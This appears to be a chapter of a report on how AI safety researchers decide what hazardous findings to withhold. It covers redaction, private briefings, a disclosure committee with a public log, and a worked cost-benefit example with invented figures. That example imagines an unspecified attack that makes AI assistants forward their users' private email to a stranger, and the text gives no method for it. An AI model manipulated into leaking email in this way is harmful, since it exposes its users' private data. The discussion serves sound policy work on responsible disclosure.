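The simplest option is to leave the dangerous details out of a paper. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* omits them, following consultation with industry partners and others, but the evidence was kept so that authorised auditors and trusted researchers could inspect it.

Redaction fails when readers can recover what was removed. Gidney's experience suggests that a team should check a redacted paper against everything else it has published, since the missing step may appear in an earlier paper on another subject. AI agents make redaction harder because they can search a whole literature for that step.

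Before publishing, researchers can also brief the people best placed to act. Google's quantum team talked to the US government first, as Anthropic did with its attack on HAWK. A briefing is most useful if the recipients can fix the problem, as the DNA suppliers could. But some recipients may prefer to leave a flaw unfixed. The US National Security Agency knew about a serious flaw in Windows for years and used it for spying. Someone stole the agency's attack tool and released it in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals across England even though Microsoft had released a fix in March. The agency had found that flaw itself, but a government that learns of one from researchers has the same incentive to keep it secret.

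A private briefing also gives the companies that receive it a head start over others. Large companies are easy to identify and contact, so small ones are more likely to miss out.

### Who decides what to withhold?

If a company makes these decisions alone, outsiders may not know whether it is protecting the public or itself. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should come out. Staff said the company wanted to keep useful ideas from competitors and avoid publishing results that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One person said it had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have seemed hostile.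 Someone close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it gave the affected companies time to fix the flaws before publication.

A cautious safety reviewer might also have chosen a six-month delay. The same paper can help a rival build a better product and help a criminal misuse one, so even an honest company may not know whether it delayed publication for commercial or safety reasons.

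Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure to make such decisions open to challenge. He worries that without one, researchers could use the exception for hazardous information as a cover for "selective opacity", hiding whatever doesn't suit them. Researchers would choose from four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What researchers release | A case that roughly fits |
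|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, tests and overall results | GPT-2 from November 2019 |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, weights or attack details | The jailbreak benchmark |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders only | The data at IBBIS |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the work and the reason for waiting, then the rest later | The full GPT-2 model before November 2019 |

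A committee including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert would decide on each restriction. It would have to record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether milder measures would work, which level it had chosen, and when it would review the decision. Any missing item would be a reason to refuse the restriction. Navaie thus puts the burden of proof on those who want secrecy, as Davis did.

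A public log would record the level, the kinds of material withheld, the date of the next review and the names of the committee members. Anyone could object that the restriction was too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date had passed. A new committee would then rule on the objection, and at least half its members would be new to the case.

The review date is the most useful part, because a restriction can stay in place after the reason for it is gone. If Google's quantum team had set one, it could have released its circuits once Schrottenloher had published his. But the proposal would not fully solve the problem at Google DeepMind. Navaie lets researchers use the same four levels to protect trade secrets, so the log should state the reason for each restriction. He also lets a company's own safety team replace the outside expert when the knowledge is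 proprietary, although strong safety claims would still need a named outside reviewer. Navaie has tried his scoring system on eight papers, but the committee procedure is untested.

Earlier proposals relied more on researchers' own judgement. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, had worked with OpenAI on publication norms since 2019. In 2021 it asked researchers to report more about their work and discuss its possible consequences openly. It asked research leaders to review those consequences earlier and praise staff who pointed out harmful ones. It also asked conferences and journals to make consequences part of peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. These steps could catch a problem before the work is finished, which Navaie's committee might not do. But they include no public log or right of appeal,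 so an outsider could not challenge a decision to withhold work.

In 2020, the NeurIPS conference required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and the following year it replaced that statement with a checklist. Its 2025 checklist asked authors who were releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse to describe their safeguards, though they could answer "no" if they gave a reason. Reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics specialists. Some conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds, as the leading security conferences do. But AI researchers often post papers online before conference review, so rejection can punish a careless release without undoing it. The threat of rejection still gives researchers some reason to be careful, because publication at a major conference matters a great deal to a young researcher's career.

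### One attack method, three ways to release it

Suppose a team finds a way to make AI assistants forward their users' private email to a stranger. The team can publish everything now, wait three months, or publish the main finding and give the working method only to approved applicants. The numbers in this example are invented and cover the next two years, with money in millions of dollars.

Let $N$ be the number of capable people who could misuse the method only because of the release, $q$ the chance that each of them does, and $L$ the loss each time. Let $D$ be the value of better defence and $S$ the value to science. Compared with telling nobody, a release is worth

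$$V = D + S - NqL.$$

Publishing the method adds 200 people able to misuse it, while tiered access adds 10 through leaks. Each of these people has a 1 per cent chance of attacking in any month when systems are exposed, and an attack costs $1 million. Under the delay and tiered access, the team tells developers at once and gives the method to nobody else for three months.

If a fix exists, developers need three months to install it. Immediate publication exposes everyone for those three months, and users who update late add another percentage point to the risk, for a total of 4 per cent. Under the other two plans, only the late updaters are exposed. If no fix exists, systems stay exposed for two years, minus the three months when the team kept the method private.

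| Fix? | Plan | $N$ | $q$ | Expected loss | $D$ | $S$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Full release | 200 | 4% | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Yes | Three-month delay | 200 | 1% | 2 | 10 | 3.5 | **11.5** |
| Yes | Tiered access | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 8.9 |
| No | Full release | 200 | 24% | 48 | 6 | 4 | −38 |
| No | Three-month delay | 200 | 21% | 42 | 6 | 3.5 | −32.5 |
| No | Tiered access | 10 | 21% | 2.1 | 5 | 1 | **3.9** |

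If a fix exists, delaying publication ranks first, because most systems are safe by the time attackers read the paper and other researchers lose only three months. Without a fix, the delay barely reduces the harm. The defensive benefit is also smaller, because users can only keep the assistants away from sensitive email. Tiered access is then the only plan better than silence, which has a value of zero.

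The second ranking depends heavily on the assumption that publication adds 200 misusers. If the method were a simple jailbreak that most attackers would find anyway, publishing it might add only 10. Full release would then be worth 7.6 even without a fix, which is more than tiered access could be worth with no leaks.

Researchers rarely know such numbers well. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on the best way to model AI risks. They also note that it is hard to get reliable probabilities from specialists. A team should therefore ignore small differences, such as 6 versus 8.9. The result without a fix is less sensitive to errors in the estimates, because the number of added misusers would have to fall from 200 to about 27 for public release to do as well as tiered access.

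### What restriction costs

The formula represents science with a single number, but restriction affects science in several ways. First, fewer people check the work. Trail of Bits could find the bugs in Google's proof only because Google had published the program that produced it. Independent checks are already scarce in AI safety. In a pilot study, Navaie found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. He was the only person rating the papers, and with such a small sample the true share could be as high as 28 per cent, but even that would be low.

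Restriction also shuts out people without the right employer. IBBIS asks applicants for their affiliation, a sensible check but an obstacle for independent researchers and people at little-known universities. The students who copied GPT-2 might well have failed such a check. They had no record in the field, and they tried unsuccessfully to contact OpenAI's researchers with questions. Yet the collection of web text they built for the project became a standard resource, with close to 500,000 downloads a month by 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

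*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the American security non-profit NTI, is meant to limit this burden by matching checks to each tool's risk and balancing security against fair access. That helps, but someone still has to pay for reviewing applicants. Microsoft could afford an endowment, while a university laboratory would probably have to take the money and time from its research.

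Approval also takes time, which matters most in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that proposed restrictions on the riskiest biological data might have covered much early research on the new coronavirus, such as studies of how mutations helped it enter cells or escape antibodies. Vaccine researchers needed those results quickly. A tiered system could include an emergency exemption, but officials would have to agree on it before the next outbreak.

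Finally, restriction can concentrate knowledge in the few companies that develop the leading models. These companies find many dangerous results themselves and often hear early about those that others find. If they publish less, outside researchers will know less about the models they are trying to assess. Some of those researchers will join the companies to see the withheld work, and will then need their employer's permission to publish what they learn.
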